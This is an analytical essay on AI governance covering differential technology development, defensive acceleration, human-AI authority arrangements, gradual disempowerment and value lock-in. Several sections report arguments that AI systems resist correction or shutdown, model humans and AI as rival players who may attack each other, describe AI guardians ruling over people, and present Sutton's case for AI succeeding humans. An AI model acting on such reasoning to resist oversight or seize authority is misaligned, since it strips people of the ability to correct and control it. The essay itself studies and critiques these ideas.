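An argument can be sound even if the company making it stands to gain, but the company's lobbying shows how much it wants the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the November essay. He points out, as Common Dreams reports, that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

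## Choosing which technologies come first

The usefulness of a delay depends on the protection people build during it, and they can start building before anyone agrees to a delay. Nick Bostrom proposed a policy based on this idea in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, which the scientist Michael Nielsen quotes at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom doubted that anyone could ban a lucrative technology completely. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on destructive self-replicating machines could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He wanted them to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines,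 antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Many supporters of differential technological development nevertheless prefer to work on protective technologies.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made the idea more precise. They look for pairs of technologies in which one reduces the risk from the other, and ask whether anyone can change their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four kinds of technology:

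- Risk-increasing technologies do harm gradually or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal power station.
- Defensive technologies reduce the danger without modifying its source, as a vaccine does.
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits at less risk, as solar panels do compared with coal.

Safety technologies can fail if they come late. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of the coded locks that the United States began adding to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Military officers resented the locks and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

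The approach depends on being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change how soon it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that people can sometimes do both. They later presented the approach as one way to generate policies, which they said governments should then judge more broadly. Sandbrink et al (2024) renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

### The same inventions in a different order

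Suppose people eventually develop every important capability, as Bostrom's technological completion conjecture predicts. They still have reason to care about the order. Imagine a future with cheap tools for designing pathogens, clean indoor air in most buildings, and vaccine platforms, which are manufacturing methods that makers can reuse for many diseases. If the pathogen tools arrive in year $t_d$ and the protection is widespread by a later year $t_p$, people spend $t_p - t_d$ years without it. If each of those years carries a chance $q$ of a disastrous release, the chance of at least one is

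$$1-(1-q)^{t_p-t_d}.$$

If $q$ is 2%, ten unprotected years bring an 18% chance of disaster. If the protection comes first and works, there are no unprotected years, even though people end up with the same technologies. In this model, getting the protection a year earlier reduces the risk as much as delaying the pathogen tools by a year. A government that can't limit those tools may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of a limit by buying air filters.

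Filters capture an airborne virus whether or not anyone has identified it. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves this to 1.5. The outbreak still grows. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which about 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus in the air, and stay at home if they test positive. If this prevents 60% of the infections that those people would have passed on, the average falls to $1.5 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.6) = 0.96$ and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infections has about 66. With the same precautions but without clean air, the average would be 1.92, and the tenth round would have about 68,000.

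A slower outbreak also leaves time to make a vaccine. With the newest platforms, developers can start from a virus's genetic sequence alone, as *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* explains. Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech were already working on vaccines made from mRNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, and when Covid arrived they could swap in sequences from the new virus. The infection rates above are invented. Air filters would not stop a pathogen that spread through food or water.

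Sandberg suggests that the order of inventions has mattered before. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks earlier vaccines would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. This is optimistic, because the colonists would also have had to share the vaccines.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

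| Field | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical defence | Solar power and batteries that keep working if the grid fails |
| Biological defence | Air filtering, wastewater monitoring, vaccines with openly published recipes |
| Cyber defence | Cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else |
| Information defence | Community Notes, in which users add corrections to misleading posts, and prediction markets |

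Buterin prefers decentralised defence partly for political reasons. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects people to fight until the strongest party rules, or to accept a protector who then never leaves. Where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, people can govern themselves. He also thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger. As examples, he cites government-funded research on more dangerous viruses, which he says may have started Covid (its origin is still disputed), and the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

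Buterin objects to slowing technology in general because delay is harmful and whoever cheats gets ahead. But AI safety researchers pointed out that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for the defensive technology to be ready. He called this the most compelling criticism he had received, and in 2025 he answered it with two kinds of restriction.

The milder one is legal liability. He would hold users responsible for the harm they do with AI, along with the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He also suggests making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe, which would give owners of data centres and laboratories a reason to secure them.

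If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that shut them down unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could keep one country's chips running while switching off another's. Consumer computers would be exempt. This is a lot of central control for a decentralist to accept, and any one of the three bodies could stop the industry by refusing to sign. Buterin still prefers it to regulation based on training cost, which he thinks goes out of date quickly. He also warns that safety rules usually exempt militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

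### Resilience instead of limits

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, also want to strengthen defences. Their policy, which they call resilience, is to make society better able to prevent harm, withstand it and recover from it. They favour early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. They would also encourage competition and openly available models, so that no company or regulator becomes a single point of failure.

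Some argue that the best place to stop misuse is often far from the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender's history and the links in the email. A limit on what models may write would block the marketer too, and the fraudster could find another model.

Most of these measures are worth having whether or not superintelligence is possible. Open models are the exception. They help many defenders if AI remains controllable, but nobody can withdraw a model once it is released, even if it turns out to be extremely dangerous. A society can rely on recovering from harm only if the harm is survivable and slow enough to respond to, as it usually has been with normal technologies.

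### Tools that serve both sides

A program that finds software flaws is equally useful to people who repair them and people who exploit them. Since the late 1980s, programmers have used fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs until something breaks. By August 2023, Google's free fuzzing service had helped to find and fix more than 10,000 security flaws in open-source software. Attackers also use fuzzing, but developers can use it before they release their software.

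Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI tool can find 80 of them. If the makers run the tool first and repair all 80, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing new. But if a tenth of customers never install the repairs, attackers can still use all 80 flaws against them. The repairs can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry attack spread through computers without the fix and disrupted British hospitals.

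A developer can apply differential development on a small scale by giving software makers a new flaw-finding model some weeks before everyone else. How much this helps also depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Early access does little for old medical devices or factory controllers that nobody can update, and it fails if the model finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

AI safety research presents a similar problem. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human judgments. They wanted to convey goals that are hard to write down, which is part of alignment. People compare pairs of outputs, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and the AI learns to produce outputs that the program rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times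 larger. Later that year the company used the method in ChatGPT, whose success intensified commercial competition.

Nielsen thinks some alignment work has plausibly sped up progress towards superintelligence and may have done more harm than good. Defenders of this work reply that companies wanted obedient products and would soon have found similar methods anyway. If a project brings adequate alignment forward by $x$ months and dangerous capability forward by $y$ months, it shortens the unprotected period only when $x$ is greater than $y$. Nobody can measure either number well, but some kinds of work are easier to judge than others. Protecting a model against theft probably adds little to what it can do, whereas teaching it to follow complicated instructions makes it much more useful for almost any purpose.

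### Can anyone choose the order correctly?

Even experts disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen points out that a missile shield looks defensive but may make a country readier to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Some people see geoengineering as a defence against climate change, and others see it as a threat to the Indian monsoon. In 2002 Bostrom wanted to speed up superintelligence, partly because it would help people defend themselves against nanotechnology. He also recommended surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny.

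Sandberg agrees that foresight often fails. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to develop stealth aircraft. But he argues that prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break most current encryption, so cryptographers are already developing replacements. Sandberg expects the approach to work worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and indirect. This is a serious problem for AI as a whole, but less of one for a specific measure such as better security around a model.

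Protective research can also create new dangers. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes vaccines that use a harmless virus to carry their ingredients into the body. Some patients are already immune to the carrier, so researchers have engineered versions that evade their antibodies. The same knowledge might help someone design a pathogen that evades immunity. Work on air filters, by contrast, gives an attacker almost no useful knowledge. Much research is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends, and this is a reason to choose carefully among protective projects rather than abandon them all.

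Whether funders have enough influence depends on the field. Markets supply safety well when customers quickly see the harm and suffer it themselves. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Other manufacturers learned from its crashes and built much safer aircraft. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is slow, hard to measure or borne by strangers, so governments and charities have to pay for more of the prevention. They can sometimes make a large difference. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, a US government agency was until recently the main funder of mRNA platforms for viral vaccines, and newly announced cuts threaten this work.

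Protective projects also need less agreement than restraint does. If ten funders each have a 30% chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one pays for it is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. But if ten developers each have a 30% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is also about 97%. Sandberg uses this contrast to argue for speeding up protection, although one funder's grant may be far too small. In AI, it would compete with some of the largest investments any industry has ever made.

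Defence may also be impossible, however early people start. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) considers "recipes for ruin", instructions that are simple and cheap to follow and would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe often depends on what people have already built, since a pathogen that would ruin one society may do little harm in another. But Nielsen suspects that some recipes would defeat any defence, in which case the only protection is to suppress the research that leads to them. Bostrom explores this possibility in his vulnerable world hypothesis. Mirror bacteria may be close to an example, because vaccines and drugs might protect some people but could hardly protect every wild plant and animal.

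## How humans and AI could stand to each other

Limits and better defences affect which AI systems people build, and in what order, but leave open how much authority those systems should have and who may overrule them. Most proposals on these questions fit one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can reverse a decision | What people owe AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as tool | The user, at every step | The user | Nothing |
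| AI as agent under human command | People choose the goal, AI chooses the means | People, if they notice in time | Nothing in law |
| AI as guardian | AI, within a mandate that people wrote | Mostly AI | Obedience, within the mandate |
| Humans and AI as parties with rights | Each party, about its own affairs | Courts, when one party wrongs the other | Whatever people promised by contract, and respect for AI property |
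| Merger or succession | Enhanced people, or AI alone | Nobody who remains an ordinary human | Room to take over, according to supporters |

The arrangements can coexist. A hospital might use one program as a tool for reading scans and another as an agent that orders supplies. A society could also slide from one arrangement into another without choosing to, and might then find it hard to go back.

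### Tools and obedient agents

People who want AI to stay under human authority usually accept both tools and agents, as long as someone can still correct or stop the system. Aguirre, who proposed the compute caps and strict liability described earlier, doubts that this could last. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligent agents would take power from people rather than give it to them. He says meaningful control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

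He gives three reasons why people could not do all this with a superintelligence. A system with a goal has a reason to resist correction, so controlling it would mean competing against a faster and better strategist. Even a perfectly aligned system's thinking would be too fast and complicated for human instructions to mean much. Companies in a race also have reasons to delegate more and supervise less.

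The second argument is the most interesting because it doesn't assume disobedience. Suppose an AI works 50 times faster than its supervisor. In the supervisor's eight-hour day, it does 400 hours of work, which would take a person ten weeks. The supervisor can ask other AI systems to watch it and write summaries, but then has to trust those systems. Patients can control what happens to them without understanding their surgeons because they can rely on second opinions, licensing boards and courts, all run by people about as capable as the surgeon. With superintelligence, the only competent second opinion would come from another AI.

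Aguirre's argument concerns systems far above human level, so it supports keeping AI below that level more than it shows that humans can't command AI in general. Import AI, a newsletter written by an Anthropic employee, credited the essay with pointing to some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) turns the case for human command into a political programme. Its preamble opposes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. Hardin (2026) explains in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that religious groups, conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive campaigners drew it up together. AI Productivity, a website about AI products, reports that more than 200 organisations signed the declaration and that it calls for mandatory shutdown mechanisms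 in all advanced AI. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote beside its signature that the liability provisions still need more detail before they can become policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in the United States to choose between pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten favoured human oversight of AI. These choices do not show how much money or convenience the respondents would give up for that oversight.

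The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a letter of formal Catholic teaching on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The pope signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of workers in industrial economies, so the date connects AI with labour. A Vatican note from January 2025, *Antiqua et Nova*, had already addressed authority, holding that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than a form of it, that only humans are moral agents, and that AI should complement people without replacing them. These claims support the tool arrangement however capable machines become. A Catholic who accepts them would object to handing moral decisions to a machine even if the machine decided well.

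### A guardian with authority over humans

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took the opposite approach in a 2012 article that asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny". The Nanny would be only mildly more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its main job would be to stop anyone from developing dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until people understood them better. It would also work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

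Goertzel's Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over power within 200 years, though to a more intelligent AI and not to a human government.

The proposal is awkwardly circular, because people would build the Nanny to gain time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, but they would already have to know how to make the Nanny safe. Goertzel's answer was to keep the Nanny's intelligence modest, which may make the problem easier without solving it. The majority rule is also weaker than it looks, because an AI that runs the world's surveillance could probably influence what most people know, and so what they would oppose.

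Guardianship can also be limited in scope. *Who is controlling whom?* considers having AI control humans in armed conflict, policing and disaster relief, where people decide under stress and with too little information. The AI veto over nuclear launches in Plan A is another example. A veto over a few acts is much less dangerous than general authority because a faulty guardian could only block those acts, but blocking a justified act can still do great harm.

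### Parties with rights against each other

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes violent conflict between humans and AGI more likely. By AGI they mean autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, whether or not the systems are conscious. Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather have a replacement that shares 80%, so it has a reason to shut the system down or reprogram it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so the system has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives the company and the government more reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

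They model this as a game in which each side can leave the other alone or try to permanently disable it. The payoffs below are invented, with the humans' payoff listed first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Humans attack** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 4 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 4 each. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help much, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to lose.

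Salib and Goldstein find a right not to be shut down too weak to prevent conflict between humans and AI. Such a right mostly moves value from one side to the other. Suppose it moves $r$ from humans to AI, so that mutual peace is worth $4-r$ to humans and $4+r$ to AI. Peace must be worth at least 6 to each side to make attacking unattractive. The AI therefore needs $r \ge 2$ and humans need $r \le -2$, so no value of $r$ works. The AI would also have little reason to believe that people would keep honouring the right as the AI's abilities grew.

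Salib and Goldstein instead propose the rights that corporations already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Ordinary trade works differently. People might give an AI computing power for its own purposes in return for a cure for a cancer, with each side getting something it values more than what it gives up. If trade brings each side a gain $g$ every year, and each values next year's gain at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, the whole series is worth

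$$\frac{g}{1-\delta}.$$

With $g = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$ this comes to 10. Mutual peace is then worth 14 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 6.

Trade makes peace stable in this game but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that is certain it will be attacked still does better by attacking. If $x$ is the probability that the other side keeps the peace, then keeping the peace is the better choice when $14x > 6x + (1-x)$, that is, when $x$ exceeds one ninth. If trade is worth only 2.5 in total, $x$ has to exceed two thirds. So the argument holds only if the gains from trade are large and stay large compared with what an AI could get by winning a conflict and doing the humans' work itself.

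Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume. Even if AI becomes better at everything, people may keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they give up less other work than AI does by doing them. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 20 repairs in an hour, and a person can write one report or make one repair. The AI gives up five reports for each repair, and the person gives up only one. If the person makes repairs for the AI in exchange for three reports each, both gain.

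This guarantees some trade, but not that the person can earn a living from it. The person makes one repair in an hour, which the AI could make in three minutes. If the land and energy that support a person for an hour could run the AI for more than three minutes, the AI or its owner can outbid the person for that land and energy.

*From Conflict to Coexistence* finds almost no other formal models of humans and AGI as opposing players, so it is hard to know how much the result depends on Salib and Goldstein's assumptions. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic about peace. It argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, since powerful agents often settle into such relations. That reasoning applies best while neither side is much stronger than the other, and this balance might not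 last as an AI grows.

### Merger and succession

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a more radical answer in *Mind Children* (1988), where he treated intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation, until the person lived in a machine. If humans and AI merged this way, the question of what people owe AI would mostly disappear, because the AI systems would be people or would once have been people.

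Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defends succession. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority decides for humanity, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or people enhanced by AI will inevitably succeed ordinary humans. He thinks people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

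His first premise is another form of technological determinism, and it fails if enough governments agree on a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject his last premise, since they think AI gains power only when people give it access to things that matter. Even if Sutton's prediction is correct, he needs a separate argument that the future he predicts would be good. Children usually replace their parents after the parents have lived out their lives, whereas AI might displace people who are still alive and never agreed to it. It is also uncertain whether the successors would experience anything. In 2014 Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls the advocates of replacing humanity an "influential fringe".

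Moravec expected ordinary people to lose in open competition with robots. Joy quoted his prediction that superior robots in a completely free market would affect humans as North American placental mammals affected South American marsupials, many of which died out. Moravec thought governments could postpone this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and supporting people with the money.

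### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose that competition even if every AI did as its owner asked. The paper applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI. An economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the fact that these institutions have always needed people to run them may matter more, though it is less visible.

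In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers, and the wages they pay turn those workers into customers whom other companies want to serve. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI might take over the new tasks as well. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would then lose business to faster competitors, and investors would prefer AI workers, which a company can copy. Students and employers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would speed up automation. In one simulated future, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete, in which case pay figures would look reassuring until quite late.

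Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 90% of spending, an amount that grows by 3% a year, and AI systems direct 10%, which grows by 20% a year. After 15 years, AI systems direct more than half of all spending. After 30 years, people spend about 2.4 times as much as at the start, but that is only 8% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and materials, or because supplying ordinary human goods is no longer profitable.

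Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas and customs have always depended on people to spread them. Those that helped people tended to spread, while those that ruined their communities usually disappeared with them. This has never prevented cruel ideologies, but it has limited how long the most destructive ones could last. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, an idea can spread because it suits machines. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions could soon bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Faster cultural change would also leave people less time to learn to resist harmful ideas.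 Many people might hardly notice these changes, because human culture could seem livelier than ever. Many Indigenous artists in North America, for example, have better tools and wider audiences than before, although their cultures have little influence in the states around them.

States have needed people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and voting rights to this need. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an order with AI, and use surveillance to stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and carried out the decisions.

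The obvious response, using one institution to repair another, carries its own risks. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for money just when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. The companies that paid most of the taxes would also have the means to lobby against the arrangement and shape public opinion about it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the route from widespread AI use through lost jobs to unaffordable necessities. It places much of the management of this risk downstream of AI development, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

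### Where the argument is open to doubt

When the paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this could happen if developers learned to align each system with its user at little extra cost. Owners of capital could tell their AI systems to protect their interests, and citizens could ask theirs to explain a law or warn them that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that knowing about a problem doesn't remove the incentive to add to it. A company can know that full automation weakens its customers as a group and still automate, because its own workers are a tiny fraction of those customers. Good AI advisers would make an agreement easier to reach, though, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to speak for people. Greenblatt's point is stronger for people who own a lot of capital than for those who have only their labour.

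The historical evidence is mixed. Slave economies depended heavily on enslaved people and did not serve them, so being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian, though other scholars dispute this. Governments also spend heavily on retired people, who mostly don't work. But in all these modern cases, most adults still work and pay taxes, and human soldiers and officials still run the state, so none of them tests what would happen if all of that changed together.

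*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Progress might instead stall before AI can do most jobs, and institutions would then still need people. It might also jump ahead so fast that people suddenly lose control before the gradual decline plays out. A limit enforced by governments would also interrupt progress, so the scenario describes what could happen without one and does not show that the outcome is impossible to prevent.

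### Testing the five arrangements

Of the five arrangements, AI as tool preserves the most leverage for people, because somebody has to use the tools. People would still lose some, because even narrow AI can replace workers. A self-driving lorry replaces its driver, and an office with enough narrow programs might need very few staff. Businesses would also be tempted to combine their tools into agents. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries held back, the strongest economies would be those whose people had the least influence.

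Human command fails this test if it means only that each system obeys its owner, because the drift they describe can happen even when every system does so. Command would also have to cover the combined effects of millions of systems, and citizens as well as owners would need a share in it.

A guardian could stop the competition that pushes companies and states to replace people by making the government independent of human cooperation from the first day. The outcome would then depend entirely on the guardian's mandate. If the guardian misunderstood human interests, people could no longer correct it by striking or rebelling.

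Giving humans and AI rights against each other might prevent a war, but people could still lose influence through peaceful trade. Salib and Goldstein would let AI own property, while Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership as a possible remedy for that loss. The two approaches may be compatible, because Salib and Goldstein see private rights as the basis for placing legal duties on AGIs, and those duties could include taxes. The taxes would last only if a state increasingly funded by AI kept them in place.

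Merging with AI keeps some people competitive by changing them. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy of computer copies of human minds, in which competition leaves mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Enhanced people might avoid that if they could agree to limit competition among themselves, but ordinary people would have needed to do the same anyway. Supporters of succession accept the loss of human control.

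Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They first suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much widely read material people still write, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more to gain from evading a rule when it costs them more income.

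## Guiding the long-term course

People could keep every AI system under control and still have no say in where civilisation is going. In much of the industrial world, cities grew, families shrank and religious belief weakened, although nobody planned all this. A civilisation has a direction when it keeps changing in the same way over many generations. People steer it only if their decisions change its direction roughly as they intended. By this test, the governments behind the Montreal Protocol steered civilisation, but Karl Marx hardly did, although he changed the twentieth century enormously.

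People who want to steer civilisation can have different aims. The most modest is to avoid ruin, such as extinction or permanent tyranny, and otherwise let events take their course. A second is to keep many different futures open to later generations. The most ambitious is to pursue a stated ideal, such as a religious or utilitarian one. These aims can conflict. A world police force might prevent ruin but close off possible futures, and settling other planets might protect people from a disaster on Earth but permanently fix who owns those planets.

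### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks that nobody is steering civilisation. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he distinguishes practices that a single firm or family can vary from norms that a whole culture shares, such as what earns respect or how many children people should have. Business methods improve because thousands of firms compete and the badly run ones fail. Shared norms improve in the same way only if many cultures compete and some of them die out. A few centuries ago the world had many small peasant cultures, often close to starvation, and a harmful norm could destroy the community that adopted it. Today a few large and similar cultures cover most of the world, and wealth and peace protect them from their mistakes. Hanson concludes that norms now drift, mostly for the worse, because most random changes to a working system damage it. His main evidence is fertility, which has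 fallen below replacement level in most rich countries.

A simple model shows why selection matters. Let $x_n$ be how far a norm has moved from a healthy starting point after $n$ generations, and let selection remove a fraction $k$ of that distance each time:

$$x_{n+1} = (1-k)\,x_n + \varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is a random step of typical size 1. Without selection, the norm is typically 10 steps away after 100 generations. With $k = 0.2$, the typical distance never exceeds about 1.7.

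Falling fertility is weak evidence that norms move at random, because contraception, women's education and the cost of housing all lead people to have fewer children. Norms that help a culture spread can also be terrible, as conquest and slavery were. Still, Hanson's account undermines the idea that, if nobody interferes, people will get the future they would have chosen. AI could make that outcome even less likely if machines came to spread most ideas, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario.

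### How AI could make values permanent

Rulers have often tried to make their society's values permanent. They failed because founders died, successors disagreed, subjects rebelled or neighbours invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that AGI could remove all these causes of failure. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They claim only that such lock-in would become technically feasible, and neither predict nor recommend it.

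1. The founders record their goals in much more detail than a constitution could, for example in an AI system that understands them thoroughly or in simulations of their own brains.
2. They store many digital copies in different places, and machines regularly compare the copies and repair any that differ.
3. AI systems apply the goals to new circumstances. When a question arises that nobody foresaw, they can start up an original copy and consult it, even long after the founders have died.
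4. Other AI systems check the ones doing the work, and replace any whose goals have changed.
5. The institution has overwhelming economic and military power, so it can defeat rebels and rivals without relying on the loyalty of human soldiers.

The storage is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose there are $2k+1$ copies, each with a small chance $p$ of corruption in any year, and that once a year machines restore whatever the majority of copies contain. If errors are independent, the record is lost only when at least $k+1$ copies go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of about

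$$\binom{2k+1}{k+1}\,p^{\,k+1}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, a single copy lasts about a thousand years on average. Five copies last about 100 million years, and nine last about eight trillion.

However, errors may not be independent, because a mistake in the original record or in the program that compares the copies would affect every copy. The institution could also fail for reasons unrelated to storage. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must keep its yearly risk of failure from all causes below about seven in ten million, and no institution in history provides evidence about risks that small. The argument also assumes that people can solve alignment. If they can't, the AI systems might lock in goals of their own.

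Finnveden and colleagues accept that a stronger alien civilisation could overthrow such an institution, and that usable energy will eventually run out. People would have their best chance of preventing lock-in before any alliance had gained overwhelming power. The founders could also include a procedure for changing the goals, which would leave less of the future fixed. One supporter of the view that this century could settle the very distant future had earlier called lock-in a weak point in his case, and his own account of it "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in most important century lock in*). *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but relies on engineering that nobody has tried.

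### The long reflection

If people may soon be able to make permanent choices, they have a strong reason to think carefully first. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first reach "existential security", where the risk of ruin is low and stays low, then spend a long time working out what kind of future is best, and only afterwards pursue it. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have both promoted this long reflection. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes a research agenda in which it might last tens of thousands of years and come before any decision to spread to other stars. Other suggested lengths range from centuries to a million years.

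Waiting would lose little if the future is as large as Bostrom supposes. On his figures, a year's delay loses roughly a billionth of the total value, so a reflection of 10,000 years loses one part in 100,000. The wait would be worthwhile if it improved the expected value of everything afterwards by more than that. Ruin during the wait is a much bigger danger. At a risk of only 0.1% per century, the chance of ruin over 10,000 years is nearly 10%, which is why Ord puts security first.

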